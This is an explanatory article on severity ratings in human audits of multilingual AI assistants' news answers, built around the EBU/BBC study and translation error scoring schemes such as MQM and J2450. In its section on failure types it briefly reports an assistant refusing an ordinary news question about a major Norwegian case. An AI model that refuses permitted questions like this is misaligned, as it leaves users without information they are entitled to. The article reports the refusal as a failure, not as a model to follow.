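# Severity ratings in human audits of multilingual AI assistants

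## How an audit arrives at a "significant issue"

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot often search the web before answering a question. Broadcasters, consumer groups and universities audit these answers by hand. They put a set of questions to the assistants and ask people who know the subject (the raters) to judge each answer. The public usually sees a single result, the percentage of answers with a "significant issue" or a similar phrase.

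That percentage depends on thousands of judgements about seriousness. Two raters may both see that an answer has a date wrong and still disagree about whether the error is serious enough to fail the answer. The severity of a flaw is how serious it is on the audit's scale, and a significant issue is a flaw that a rater grades above the line at which the audit counts an answer as failing. Moving that line changes the percentage even though the answers stay the same. In a multilingual audit, each language also needs its own raters, and nobody can see directly whether the raters in Lisbon drew the line in the same place as the raters in Helsinki.

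*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025) is one of the largest audits of this kind. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, carried it out with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters graded answers in 14 languages and found a significant issue in 45% of them.

### From an answer to a percentage

A rater first has to notice that something is wrong, which is hard when the answers are fluent and cite sources. In an answer that the Flemish broadcaster VRT collected, ChatGPT said that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 "analyzed" extreme weather events in 2024. The sentence looks plausible, and a rater would have to open the cited source to find that researchers had recorded 219 events, had enough information to investigate 29 of them, and saw the influence of climate change in 25 of those 29. Journalists in the study reported that a single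 answer could take them several hours to check. A rater with less time misses flaws like this one, so they are never graded.

Next the rater assigns the flaw to a criterion, which is one aspect the audit grades, such as accuracy or sourcing. Many flaws fit more than one. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot presented the White House explanation as fact, although several economists had refuted it. The evaluator objected that a claim had been turned into a fact, but a colleague could have filed the same flaw under accuracy or missing context. The choice hardly affects a count of issues of any kind, as long as the flaw gets the same grade either way, but it considerably affects the separate figures for accuracy and context.

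Raters then grade the error's severity, and two raters may grade the same error differently. The BBC asked ChatGPT about Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction a court had quashed after he spent more than 38 years in prison. ChatGPT answered that Merseyside Police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way. The BBC's journalist called this "materially inaccurate and materially unfair" to the police and expected it to lead to an editorial complaint. The wrong order makes it look as if the police had waited for the court. But a rater who read the sentence mainly to learn whether the police were looking for the real killer might have filed the same error under the same criterion and graded it as minor.

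Finally, the auditors combine each answer's grades into one verdict, and the verdicts into a percentage. In the EBU/BBC study, an answer counted toward the 45% if it had a significant issue on at least one criterion, so an answer with one such issue counted as much as an answer with five. For example, Radio France collected a Gemini answer about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute that used a satirical radio segment as a factual source, altered a quotation from it, linked to an unrelated video from another news outlet and gave almost no context. That answer counted the same as an otherwise sound answer without a link.

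A rating is reliable to the extent that another rater, working alone on the same answer, would do the same at each of these steps. Researchers estimate reliability by having several people grade the same items independently and measuring how far they agree. Validity is whether the grade tracks what the audit is meant to find out, which for news answers is presumably whether a reader comes away with a wrong idea of events.

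A rating can be very reliable but not very valid. The EBU/BBC team counted every answer without a direct link to a specific source as having a significant sourcing issue. A short computer program can find such answers by searching for "http", and it will return the same list every time, so reliability is close to perfect. But the missing link may not have misled a reader whose answer was otherwise correct. Context plainly affects what readers understand, but grades for it are less reliable because raters have to decide how much a non-expert needs to know, and they can reasonably disagree. Poor reliability also limits validity, since a grade that depends heavily on who gave it cannot closely track anything else.

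### How the EBU and the BBC set up their study

The BBC ran the first round alone, published it in February 2025, and found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers. For the second round, the project team drew up 30 "core" questions from real audience searches, among them "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". The team selected questions by how many broadcasters had published something the assistants could use, not by difficulty. Eighteen broadcasters translated the questions into their own language and four asked them in English. The Finnish broadcaster Yle worked in both Finnish and Swedish, so 22 broadcasters produced 23 sets of ratings.

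Each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025, in a new chat each time, and asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's sources where possible. Thirty questions, four assistants and 23 sets allowed for 2,760 answers, of which 2,709 remained after refusals, failed attempts and absent evaluators. The journalists also graded 353 answers to "custom" questions about local and national news, but the headline figures exclude these.

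The choice of questions alone can change the result greatly. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The organisers also had to choose the questions earlier than in the BBC's first round, so fewer of them concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants are known to handle badly.

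The grading was done by 271 journalists, who each graded about ten core answers on average. The organisers removed the assistants' names, marked each answer with its date, and told the journalists to judge it by the facts as of that day. The journalists graded accuracy (with a separate question for direct quotations), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialisation and context. Editorialisation here means adding a point of view that was not in the cited material. For each question, the journalist chose between no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know", and described any significant issue in a free-text field.

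The rating then depends on the line between "some issues" and "significant issues". For all the questions, the EBU's test was whether the problem would have "a material or significant impact" on the aspect under review. The scale for accuracy was more concrete. "Some issues" meant minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead the reader, and "significant issues" meant inaccuracies that could. In the toolkit that accompanied the study, the BBC/EBU team described a significant issue more simply, as something that "could materially mislead the user". These wordings differ slightly, and all of them leave raters to judge what counts as "material".

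To make those judgements consistent, the central team supplied written and video briefings, an explanation of the approach, definitions of the questions and grades, and examples for every question of the difference between some and significant issues. Research specialists had reviewed the wording beforehand. Coordinators at each broadcaster then briefed their own journalists. Rating specialists use the term calibration for training raters and checking that they apply a scale in the same way. The briefings provided the training, but the report describes no practice round in which journalists from different broadcasters graded the same answers and compared results. Because the 22 organisations held separate briefings, each newsroom could have interpreted "material" in its own way.

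The choice of raters also affects validity. Journalists know what careful reporting looks like, and they know their own outlet's coverage, which helps them spot misquotations. But their employers have a stake in the outcome. CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright, and the EBU used the results to press for regulation. Hiding the assistants' names protects the comparison between assistants, but not the overall level of reported issues, because every rater knew that a machine had written the answer. The editorialisation criterion also reflects the broadcasters' interests. It covered only opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster, and the study treated these as significant where they could undermine the broadcaster's impartiality. That may well be a real harm, but it is partly a harm to the broadcaster. The study also did not test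 the answers on readers, so nobody knows how often the answers that failed would have misled someone.

### The results, and the band below the line

Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue. The share rose to 81% when the EBU also counted answers with "some issues". Sourcing was the most frequent cause, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Gemini had the highest rate of significant issues, 76%, largely because of its sourcing. The rate was 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity.

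Journalists found a flaw in 81% of the answers and rated 45% as having a significant issue. The other 36%, roughly 975 answers, had a flaw that a journalist graded as not quite serious enough to be significant. If somewhat stricter raters had moved a quarter of these up, the headline figure would have been 54%. More lenient raters could have lowered it in the same way, but the published figures don't show how many of the significant grades were close calls.

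The same pattern appears within single criteria. Across the four assistants, the published counts for factual accuracy (excluding the separate question on quotations) add up to 464 answers with significant issues, 840 with some issues, 1,364 with none and 41 where the journalist did not know. The corresponding totals for the context criterion are 376, 839, 1,467 and 27. Under both criteria, "some issues" was about twice as common as "significant issues", so moving a small share of answers from the first grade to the second increases the number of significant issues by a larger share. If journalists had rated one in ten of the "some issues" answers for accuracy as significant instead, the number of significant accuracy issues would have risen by 18%.

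"Don't know" ratings also have a minor effect on the results. The published percentages can be reproduced only if answers with that rating stay in the total, so an answer nobody could verify counts as having no significant issue on that criterion. These ratings were rare for accuracy and context but more common for the question on separating opinion from fact, where they applied to 123 answers (4.5%).

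### The spread between broadcasters

All of this matters more because the 23 groups of raters arrived at different figures. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% in the lowest set to 67% in the highest.

Some spread is bound to appear by chance, because each set contained only about 120 core answers. The standard error of a share p measured on n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.45 and n = 120, this is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 120) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about plus or minus 9 points. If every set had the same underlying rate of 45%, nearly all of them should fall between 36% and 54%, and even the most extreme of the 23 sets would typically be only about 9 points from the average. The actual extremes are 19 points below the average and 22 points above it, each more than four standard errors away, which chance alone does not explain.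 Judging from this range, and assuming that the differences are roughly bell-shaped, the underlying rates seem to vary with a standard deviation of something like 10 points, about double the sampling error.

The formula treats the 120 answers as independent, but they were not quite, because a dozen or so journalists shared each set and a journalist who grades severely does so on all ten of their answers. That widens the margin. To produce the whole spread, though, about half of all the variation in grades would have to come from differences between journalists rather than between answers, which would be a more serious problem for the audit than a wide margin.

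The separate criteria show the same thing. The last column of the table gives the 95% margin for a set of 120 answers at the overall rate. The table omits the criteria that applied to only some of the answers (quotations and editorialisation).

| Significant issues with | All sets | Lowest set | Highest set | Margin from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 45% | 26% | 67% | ±9 points |
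| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% | 40% | ±7 points |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% | ±8 points |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% | 17% | ±4 points |
| Sufficient context | 14% | 4% | 24% | ±6 points |

In the accuracy row, results varied far more with the newsroom that asked the questions and graded the answers than with the assistant that answered them. On the pooled answers, the four assistants were all between 18% and 22%, while the broadcasters ranged from 8% to 40%.

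The EBU report offers several possible reasons why the newsrooms differed: how much source material exists in a language, how well the assistants handle that language, how visible a broadcaster is online, how its website is built, and which answers happened to be in the sample. The project took considerable care to have everyone interpret the questions and the scale the same way, but according to the report, differences in calibration "are also likely to contribute to some of the variation". The report cannot determine how much, because each group graded only the answers its own broadcaster had collected, which makes a strict newsroom indistinguishable from one that received bad answers.

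Language cannot fully explain the differences between broadcasters. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, and the BBC both asked their questions in English, but DW reported significant issues in 53% of answers and the BBC in 37%. The comparison is rough because the BBC's figure covers 237 answers, including those to its custom questions, and each broadcaster asked for its own sources. Still, the 16-point gap is nearly three standard errors if DW's figure is based on its roughly 120 core answers.

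According to the report, the research was not designed to compare countries or languages. The check for improvement since the first round used only the BBC's results (51% then, 37% now), and even there the assistants' product versions and some details of the method had changed. However, the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), put the 45% in the headline and followed it with "regardless of language or territory". That phrase is accurate if it means that every broadcaster found the problem, since more than a quarter of the answers failed even in the lowest set. But the rate ranged from 26% to 67%, so the phrase is misleading if readers take it to mean that the rate is about the same everywhere.

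### Which errors the quality check could remove

Before publication, the project team at each broadcaster checked every issue that a journalist had rated significant to see whether the evidence was clear and the classification correct. It also checked that journalists had logged sourcing issues properly. When cases looked inconsistent, the team compared them with similar ones and, if necessary, consulted the journalist and the central project team. The central team did a further review once it had the data. Each broadcaster remained responsible for the quality of its own data set.

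This is more than many audits do, and it should have removed a good number of exaggerated or poorly supported grades. But it worked mainly in one direction. A reviewer who looks only at significant issues can lower a grade that is too high. An answer in which the journalist noticed nothing, or noticed something serious and called it "some issues", does not come up for review. (The sourcing check is a partial exception, because a missing link is easy to find whatever the journalist had put down.)

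Removing false alarms can make an audit's failure rate less accurate, because false alarms partly offset missed flaws. In a hypothetical case, 60 of a broadcaster's 120 answers have a significant issue. Its journalists catch 48 of these, miss 12, and wrongly flag 6 sound answers, so they report 54 failures, or 45%, when the true figure is 50%. A flawless quality check then removes the 6 false alarms, and the result falls to 48 failures, or 40%. Nobody knows whether the real study had this problem. If the journalists missed few flaws, the check improved the figure. The direction of the effect depends on the number of misses, which the team had no procedure for counting.

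The check also improved consistency within broadcasters more than consistency between them. The first reviewers worked inside each organisation, had briefed its journalists, and presumably shared their idea of what was serious. In a lenient newsroom, reviewers had fewer flags to check, and nothing prompted them to ask whether there should have been more. Only the central team could compare newsrooms, and it would have needed translations for most of the 14 languages.

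This kind of review also doesn't measure reliability, because the reviewer sees the first rater's grade and reasons before forming a view, which makes agreement likely. To measure how often two journalists would grade an answer alike, both have to grade it without seeing the other's grade. The EBU report's account of its method covers the questions, briefing, grading and review, but includes no sample of answers with two independent ratings and no coefficient of agreement. The omission is understandable, since one answer can take hours to grade, but even a modest sample would have helped a lot. A second rating for every tenth answer would have added 271 ratings, one for each journalist who took part.

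### The age of the figures

The answers date from May and June 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o by default and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models. According to the authors, ChatGPT's default had already changed to a version of GPT-5 in the week before publication. The 45% figure therefore describes versions of the assistants that people no longer use.

At publication, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No second multi-country round appears to have come out by early December 2026. When the EBU called for new rules on AI and news at a United Nations side event in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 45% and 31% figures from October 2025.

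The closest thing to an update is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), though its design is different. Over 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues tested six models, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day reporting by six regional BBC services in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Software scored the answers. The best systems picked the correct option more than 90% of the time in multiple-choice form, and did 11 to 13% worse when they had to answer freely. Those are high scores for events only hours old, but the software only marked factual answers right or wrong. It did not grade how serious an error was or check for missing context or opinions presented as fact, so an assistant could do very well on this test and still have a panel of journalists fail a large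 share of its answers.

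## Severity levels and weights in translation error typologies

Companies that buy translations had to decide which errors are serious long before anyone audited AI assistants. A car maker cannot check its repair manual in twenty languages itself, so it pays evaluators to review a sample, record the errors and judge whether the translation is good enough. To do this consistently, the evaluators use an error typology, a list of the kinds of error they may find, such as omissions, wrong terms or grammatical mistakes.

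Errors of the same type can differ in severity. Leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" changes an invitation to grandma into a suggestion to eat her, but most missing commas matter only to an editor. Transius, a University of Geneva centre for legal and institutional translation, notes in its scoring guide that a punctuation error can be critical in a sensitive passage and have no significant effect elsewhere. A fixed penalty for every missing comma would be too harsh for the harmless ones or too lenient for the dangerous ones. Translation evaluators therefore came to record both the type and the severity of an error.

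### The first industry schemes

The Localization Industry Standards Association (LISA), a trade body for companies that adapt products to foreign markets, produced one of the early schemes, the LISA QA model, which the translation program memoQ still includes. memoQ's *Edit LQA model* explains that in models of this kind, the evaluator puts each mistake into a category, which can have one or more severity levels. The program then adds up the penalty points for the mistakes, and a higher total means a worse translation. Severity levels are optional in memoQ, so a client can choose to just count errors.

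In 1997 the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) set up a task force to give car makers a common measure for translated service information, the instructions that mechanics follow. *Deploying the SAE J2450 Translation Quality Metric in MT Projects* (Schütz, 1999) describes the task force's three-step proposal, in which the evaluator assigns each error to one of eight classes, marks it as serious or minor, and gives it a weight from 1 to 5, where 1 means that the error has hardly any consequences for the repair.

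The SAE issued the J2450 metric in December 2001. According to EC Innovations' *J2450*, a translation company's guide, the metric has seven error categories, and an error's category and severity determine its weight. A wrong term adds 5 points if it is serious and 2 if it is minor, and an omission adds 4 or 2. Style errors add no points, and SAE International's *J2450_200112 Translation Quality Metric* (2001) gives this as the reason not to use the metric for marketing texts or owner's manuals.

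Under J2450, an evaluator who cannot decide between serious and minor must choose serious, to avoid underestimating a potentially significant error (Milestone Localization, *Introduction to SAE J2450*). This makes sense for brake repairs, but it raises the number of errors rated serious. The EBU's quality check mainly had the opposite effect.

The consequences that matter also depend on who will use the evaluation. Schütz, who wanted to apply J2450 to machine translation, gave every spelling error the most serious grade, even though a mechanic would read past most such errors. He did so because a misspelling by a machine points to a fault in its dictionary or text generation that a developer should repair.

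### MQM and ISO 5060

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of two EU research projects between 2012 and 2018, provides a large hierarchy of error types from which users pick the ones they need. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), the MQM specification at the time recommended four severity levels (none, minor, major and critical), with 0, 1, 10 and 100 points. The defaults in a more recent MQM document, *Preliminary Stage*, are 0, 1, 5 and 25, so the most severe errors now count as much as 25 minor ones instead of 100.

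MQM keeps type and severity apart in the arithmetic as well. For each type and severity level, the penalty is

penalty = number of errors × weight of the type × severity multiplier.

The type weight is 1 unless the user changes it. A law firm, for example, can double the weight of terminology errors without redefining "major". Error type and severity are harder to separate in J2450, which has different built-in weights for a serious wrong term and a serious omission.

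The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its own guidance, ISO 5060, in February 2024. It covers evaluation by humans of both human and machine translations, and ISO's *Translation services* (2024) has separate clauses for the error typology, the type weights, the severity levels and critical errors. The 2022 draft, ISO's *Translation services* (2022), defined severity by what an error does to the purpose of the text:

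- A minor error does not prevent the translation from fulfilling its intended purpose.
- A major error might prevent it.
- A critical error does prevent it.

The draft also mentioned a neutral level as an example. Balbo, in *ISO 5060:2024*, writes that users of the published standard decide what counts as critical, and gives the example of a single wrong number in a medical translation. Balbo adds that the standard is guidance and that companies cannot obtain certification for it.

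These definitions work well when a client has stated the purpose but are harder to apply when the evaluator has to guess it. Under the draft, a major error "might prevent" what a critical error "prevents", so the evaluator needs some idea of how likely the reader is to act on the error. A wrong dose in a patient leaflet is clearly critical, but the same error in a novel probably isn't even major.

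### How Freitag and colleagues adapted MQM

Freitag and colleagues at Google wanted an MQM scheme for comparing machine translation systems on many kinds of text. They took news texts from the 2020 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), translated from English into German and from Chinese into English. For each language pair, six professional translators checked ten sets of translations, including some by humans. Three of the six annotated each segment, usually one or a few sentences.

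The translators highlighted every error they found and gave it a type and one of three severity levels. Their instructions define a major error as one that "may confuse or mislead the reader", either because it changes the meaning significantly or because it appears in a visible or important part of the text. This is close to the EBU's test of whether an inaccuracy could materially mislead. A minor error doesn't mislead readers, but they would notice it or find the text less clear or appealing because of it. The neutral level doesn't affect the score. Translators can use it to note wording they would have preferred, without recording a matter of taste as an error.

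The paper also describes the levels more briefly, with major errors as actual errors and minor ones as imperfections. By that description, a wrong verb ending would be major even if it misled nobody. The translators seem to have followed the longer definition, since they graded only 5% of the grammar errors in the German translations as major, and 18% of those in the English ones.

Many MQM schemes have a critical level above major, for errors that do disproportionate harm in a particular application. Freitag and colleagues dropped this level because they were testing translation systems in general, not for a specific application. They also expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective, and the line between major and minor to be easier to see. They made this judgement when they designed the scheme, and did not test it by having translators use the scheme with and without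 the critical level.

They then needed weights to turn the errors into a score for each segment:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to pick out single errors ("non-translation") | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error, except punctuation | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

Freitag and colleagues arrived at the weight of 5 for a major error by experiment. They fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. MQM recommended 10 at the time. For each weight, they tested how stable the ranking of the translation systems was by resampling, which means recalculating a result on many random draws from the same data. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart.

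A weight of 5 is good for ranking translation systems. Freitag and colleagues did not ask readers whether a misleading sentence is five times as bad as a clumsy one, and their experiment could not have measured this. An audit that borrows the weight is using a number chosen to solve a different problem.

Minor punctuation errors had a weight of 0.1 because choices such as the style of quotation marks rarely affect meaning and software can easily correct them. A comma error that changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat grandma", still counts as a major error. The reduction matters because punctuation made up a fifth of all errors in the German translations. Punctuation accounted for less than 2% of the machine translations' penalty points in German, but would have accounted for roughly 13% at the normal weight of 1.

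A segment too garbled to analyse scored 25, the worst possible score, because translators could record at most five errors per segment and major errors counted five points each. If they found more than five errors, they recorded the five most severe. The cap keeps one long, bad segment from dominating a system's average, but it also hides the difference between five errors and fifteen.

### One major error against six minor ones

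Suppose two assistants answer a question about when a rail strike begins. Answer A gives the wrong day but has no other errors. Answer B gives the right day but has six small flaws, including a misspelled name, an outdated job title and an awkward sentence. A rater grades the wrong day as major and the six flaws as minor. With a weight of 5 for major errors and 1 for minor errors, A gets 5 points and B gets 6, so B is the worse answer. If the major weight is 10 instead, A gets 10 points and is the worse answer. Under a rule that fails every answer with a major error, only A fails.

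Other organisations use different weights. *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, gives a minor error a weight of 50, a major error 150 and a critical error 1,500, so three minor errors equal a major one. The next table gives the result under several rules, assuming that the two answers are equally long and all error types have the same weight. For J2450, it treats all the errors as wrong terms.

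| Rule | A (one major error) | B (six minor errors) | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues, without the cap | 5 | 6 | B |
| Earlier MQM recommendation | 10 | 6 | A |
| European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation | 150 | 300 | B |
| J2450 | 5 | 12 | B |
| Any major error fails the answer | fails | passes | A |

If each answer were a single segment, the five-error cap would produce a tie in the first row, because the rater could record only five of B's six flaws.

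The raters in this example found the same errors and graded them alike, but the verdict still depends on the scoring rule. It changes at a weight of 6, and choosing a number above or below that means deciding how many small annoyances are as bad as one missed train. More careful rating cannot settle that question. A publisher checking a brochure may reasonably prefer A, which needs only one correction, whereas a traveller would much rather have B.

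Failing an answer for any major error also involves a value judgement, although the rule has no visible weights. It ignores minor errors, however many there are. The EBU's 45% figure follows this rule, with "significant issue" in place of "major error". Its 81% figure follows a stricter rule, under which A and B both fail.

Weights matter less when an evaluator averages over thousands of segments. Freitag and colleagues found that counting only major errors ranked the translation systems almost exactly as the full score did. Counting only minor errors could give a very different order. One of the human translations from Chinese had the most minor errors of all ten sets but the second-best score overall, and it had so few major errors that it would have stayed second even if both kinds had been weighted equally. Weights matter more in an audit that passes or fails individual answers, because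 changing them can reverse the verdict on an answer near the threshold.

The top of the scale varies more than the middle. The translation platforms Phrase and Lokalise both count a major error as five minor ones, but a critical error equals 10 minor ones in Phrase's recommended settings and 15 in Lokalise's. For the European Parliament it equals 30. Its translation department subtracts the penalty from 100 after dividing by the length of the sample:

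mark = 100 − 100 × penalty points / characters.

In a sample of 1,500 characters, the smallest size the formula allows, a minor error deducts about 3 points and a major error deducts 10. A critical error, with its multiplier of 1,500, deducts all 100, however good the rest of the translation is. In a sample of 6,000 characters, however, the same critical error deducts only 25 points, so an otherwise perfect translation still scores 75.

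Length is a problem for every scheme that adds up errors. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, pointed out that a segment with two major errors gets 10 penalty points under the weights of 5 and 1, and that the same text pasted twice gets 20, although its quality has not changed. Dividing by length solves this but dilutes single grave errors, as in the Parliament's formula. A rule that fails any answer with a major error is more likely to fail long answers, because they have more places for one to occur.

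### Letting the rater do the weighing

Kocmi and colleagues proposed Error Span Annotation (ESA) partly to avoid fixed weights. The rater first highlights every problematic span and marks it as minor (such as a flaw in grammar or style) or major (such as a changed meaning), without naming the type of error. A special tag marks missing content. The rater then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100, with all the marks still visible. The scale has labels as a guide: no meaning preserved at 0, some at 33, most at 66, and a perfect translation at 100.

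The marks mainly serve to make the rater look closely before scoring. The rater sets the official score directly, without a formula. An example from Kocmi and colleagues shows the advantage. A translation system rendered "I've entered the burrata dimension" in German with a verb for typing something in. The wrong verb also required the wrong auxiliary, so the rater marked two places, and a formula would have penalized the same mistake twice. The rater gave the segment 70 out of 100. In the researchers' test on English–German translations, the raters' scores also matched the ranking from an earlier, high-quality MQM annotation better than scores calculated from the marks did.

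This leaves the value judgement to the raters, who may each make it differently. One rater might give answer A 40 and answer B 80, while a colleague who marked the same errors might score them the other way round. The labels on the scale probably favour B, since they refer only to meaning and B's flaws leave the meaning intact. But an auditor can no longer look up how many minor errors equal a major one. An auditor who kept the error marks can still recalculate the scores with a different weight, though not as easily as with MQM.

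### Two levels or five

ESA has two severity levels, as does the MQM version by Freitag and colleagues, not counting its neutral level. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin et al., 2026) argues that two levels are too coarse because modern systems make fewer gross mistakes, so good translations differ in subtler errors, some of which are clearly worse than minor but not major. The paper's protocol, RATE, therefore has five levels. Level 5 is for critical errors that severely affect meaning or readability, level 3 is for moderate errors between the traditional minor and major, and level 1 is for tiny or debatable flaws that even a native speaker might overlook.

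RATE raters also choose from a short list of error types and give each segment separate scores for accuracy and fluency. The RATE Score is the sum of the severity levels, so a level-5 error counts as much as five level-1 errors. If answer A's wrong day is rated 5 and each of answer B's six flaws is rated 2, B scores far worse, 12 to 5. Popov and colleagues also calculate a conventional MQM score, which treats levels 4 and 5 as major, treats levels 2 and 3 as minor, and leaves out level 1.

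To test the protocol, 13 professional translators annotated eight Russian versions of English texts, seven by machines and one by a human. They found an average of 4.66 errors per segment. More than a quarter of these (1.25 per segment) were at level 3, between minor and major, which a two-level scale lacks. If the translators had been forced to choose and had called all of these errors major, the number of major errors per segment would have risen by 72%, from 1.74 to 2.99. This is good evidence that many errors fall near the line between minor and major, though people also tend to use a middle option when they are offered one.

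With Popov and colleagues' MQM score, all eight translations differed significantly from one another. The original WMT annotations, made with ESA, split them into only four groups, and annotations by Popov and colleagues' own ESA raters split them into five. This result is weaker evidence for using five severity levels than it first appears, because the MQM score merges the five levels into two, so the finer scores did not produce the separation. With the RATE Score, which keeps all five levels, the top three translations were statistically indistinguishable. Popov and colleagues consider that a fair result, because the human translation was more fluent and the other two, both machine translations, were more accurate.

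Skill and time are a more likely explanation. The RATE translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each segment and translation, compared with 2.5 minutes for the in-house ESA raters and 34 seconds in the WMT campaign. They had also passed a stricter selection process. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would have the same people use each protocol, which they lacked the resources to do. The error counts also fit this explanation. The in-house raters, who had two severity levels and less time, found nearly as many major errors (1.68 per segment) as the RATE translators, and most of the difference was in smaller errors.

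The case for fewer levels is that raters will agree more often. Every extra level adds a boundary on which two raters can disagree, and each boundary needs a definition, which is hard to write. RATE has five levels, but its instructions contain only three general descriptions: one for levels 4 and 5, one for 2 and 3, and one for 1. A translator choosing between a 4 and a 5 has hints for some error types but no general rule. Level 3 is also unclear because the instructions group it with the minor errors, while the paper places it between minor and major.

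Raters may not use fine distinctions even when a scale offers them. The ESA scores in Popov and colleagues' data cluster at round numbers, so in practice raters used far fewer than the scale's 101 points.

Direct evidence that two levels are more reliable than five is just as scarce. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level based on their expectations. Kocmi and colleagues found that ESA was about a third faster than MQM, but both protocols distinguished minor from major errors, so the comparison didn't test the effect of the number of levels. Two levels don't guarantee consistency. When Kocmi and colleagues' MQM annotators marked the same texts again two months later, about four in ten of the errors they marked both times got a different severity. Popov and colleagues report how often their ESA raters marked the same errors, but give no agreement figure for the five levels.

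How much a disagreement changes the total score also depends on the scale. With weights of 1 for minor errors and 5 for major ones, two raters who disagree about a borderline error differ by 4 points. On the RATE scale they might choose 3 and 4 and differ by 1. Five levels could therefore produce more disagreements and still give steadier total scores. An audit that reports the share of failed answers loses this advantage, because moving an error from 3 to 4 would turn a pass into a fail, just as moving it from minor to major does.

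With five levels, such an audit could show which answers fall near the pass/fail line. The EBU's "some issues" grade covers both answers that nearly failed and answers with trivial faults, and separating them now would require grading the answers again. Had the journalists used a finer scale, the EBU could have reported how many answers were one step short of failing and still combined the grades into the same headline figure. That would help only if journalists placed the pass/fail line as consistently with five levels as with two, which an auditor could check on a small sample before choosing the scale.

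## Writing severity definitions for assistant answers

An evaluator can find omissions and additions in a translation by comparing it with the original, and then only has to decide how much they matter. An assistant's answer has no original, so raters have to compare it with the facts at the time, the sources it cites and what the person asking needed to know. These comparisons can give different results. When CBC asked what NATO does, Copilot replied that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. This matched the 2023 CBC article it cited but was out of date, because Sweden had joined in 2024.

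A definition written for translations, such as MQM's for a major error, does not specify which of these comparisons raters should use. It also doesn't cover flaws specific to question answering, such as a refusal to answer.

### What can be wrong with an answer

*News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) sorts the problems that journalists found during the EBU/BBC study into 38 "failure modes". Fourteen concern sourcing and eight accuracy. The others cover direct quotations, context, opinion presented as fact, editorialisation, and a mixed group of "operational" issues such as refusals, language and tone.

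The list sorts errors by type and has no severity levels, but some types include a threshold. An omission counts only if it makes the answer inaccurate or misleading, and an outdated statement counts only if it makes the answer inaccurate. A rater who finds a harmless omission therefore has no category for it. This suits a guide to problems that developers should fix, but an audit that used the list as its rating form would leave many minor errors unrecorded.

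Missing context is much harder to grade than an omission in a translation, because every answer leaves out nearly everything that could be said about its subject. When the Italian broadcaster Rai asked Copilot how the recovery of the Bayesian, a sunken superyacht, was going, the answer did not mention that a diver had died during the preparations almost a month earlier. Rai's evaluator had a good reason to object, because the accident had considerably delayed the recovery. The objection would have been weaker if it had rested only on the death being newsworthy.

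An answer can be poorly sourced but still correct. Perplexity gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK 19 links in an answer about the Myanmar earthquake and referred to only three of them. That is a nuisance for readers who want to check the answer, but it does not mislead them about the earthquake. In other cases, relying on a bad source makes the answer wrong. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" based on an article from 2006.

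A refusal doesn't mislead anyone either, but it leaves the user without an answer. When NRK asked about the Frosta case, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients, Copilot refused to discuss it, although it was one of Norway's biggest news stories. Excluding refusals hardly affected the EBU's percentages, because the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. In the BBC's first round, however, Gemini alone refused 12. If an assistant mostly refuses questions it would have got wrong, leaving out the refusals makes it look better than it is.

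Some answers are useless without being refusals. The Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne asked ChatGPT why East Germany votes for the AfD, a far-right party, and received a guide to restaurants in Kyiv. That answer would pass a test that only checked whether it could mislead someone about German politics.

Overconfidence is difficult to rate because the rater has to know how certain the evidence is, as well as whether a statement is true. After the Myanmar earthquake, a US Geological Survey model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the agency had initially estimated that the death toll could exceed 10,000. That statement is not false, but a reader would probably think such a toll was more likely than 35%.

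Finally, the answer can be in the wrong language. Suspilne asked Perplexity a question in Ukrainian and got an answer in Bulgarian. The Toolkit has a category for this, but none for the wrong variety of a language, such as Brazilian Portuguese for a user in Portugal. Most differences between varieties are only irritating, but some change the meaning. In Brazil a "bilhão" is a thousand million, while in Portugal a "bilião" is a million million.

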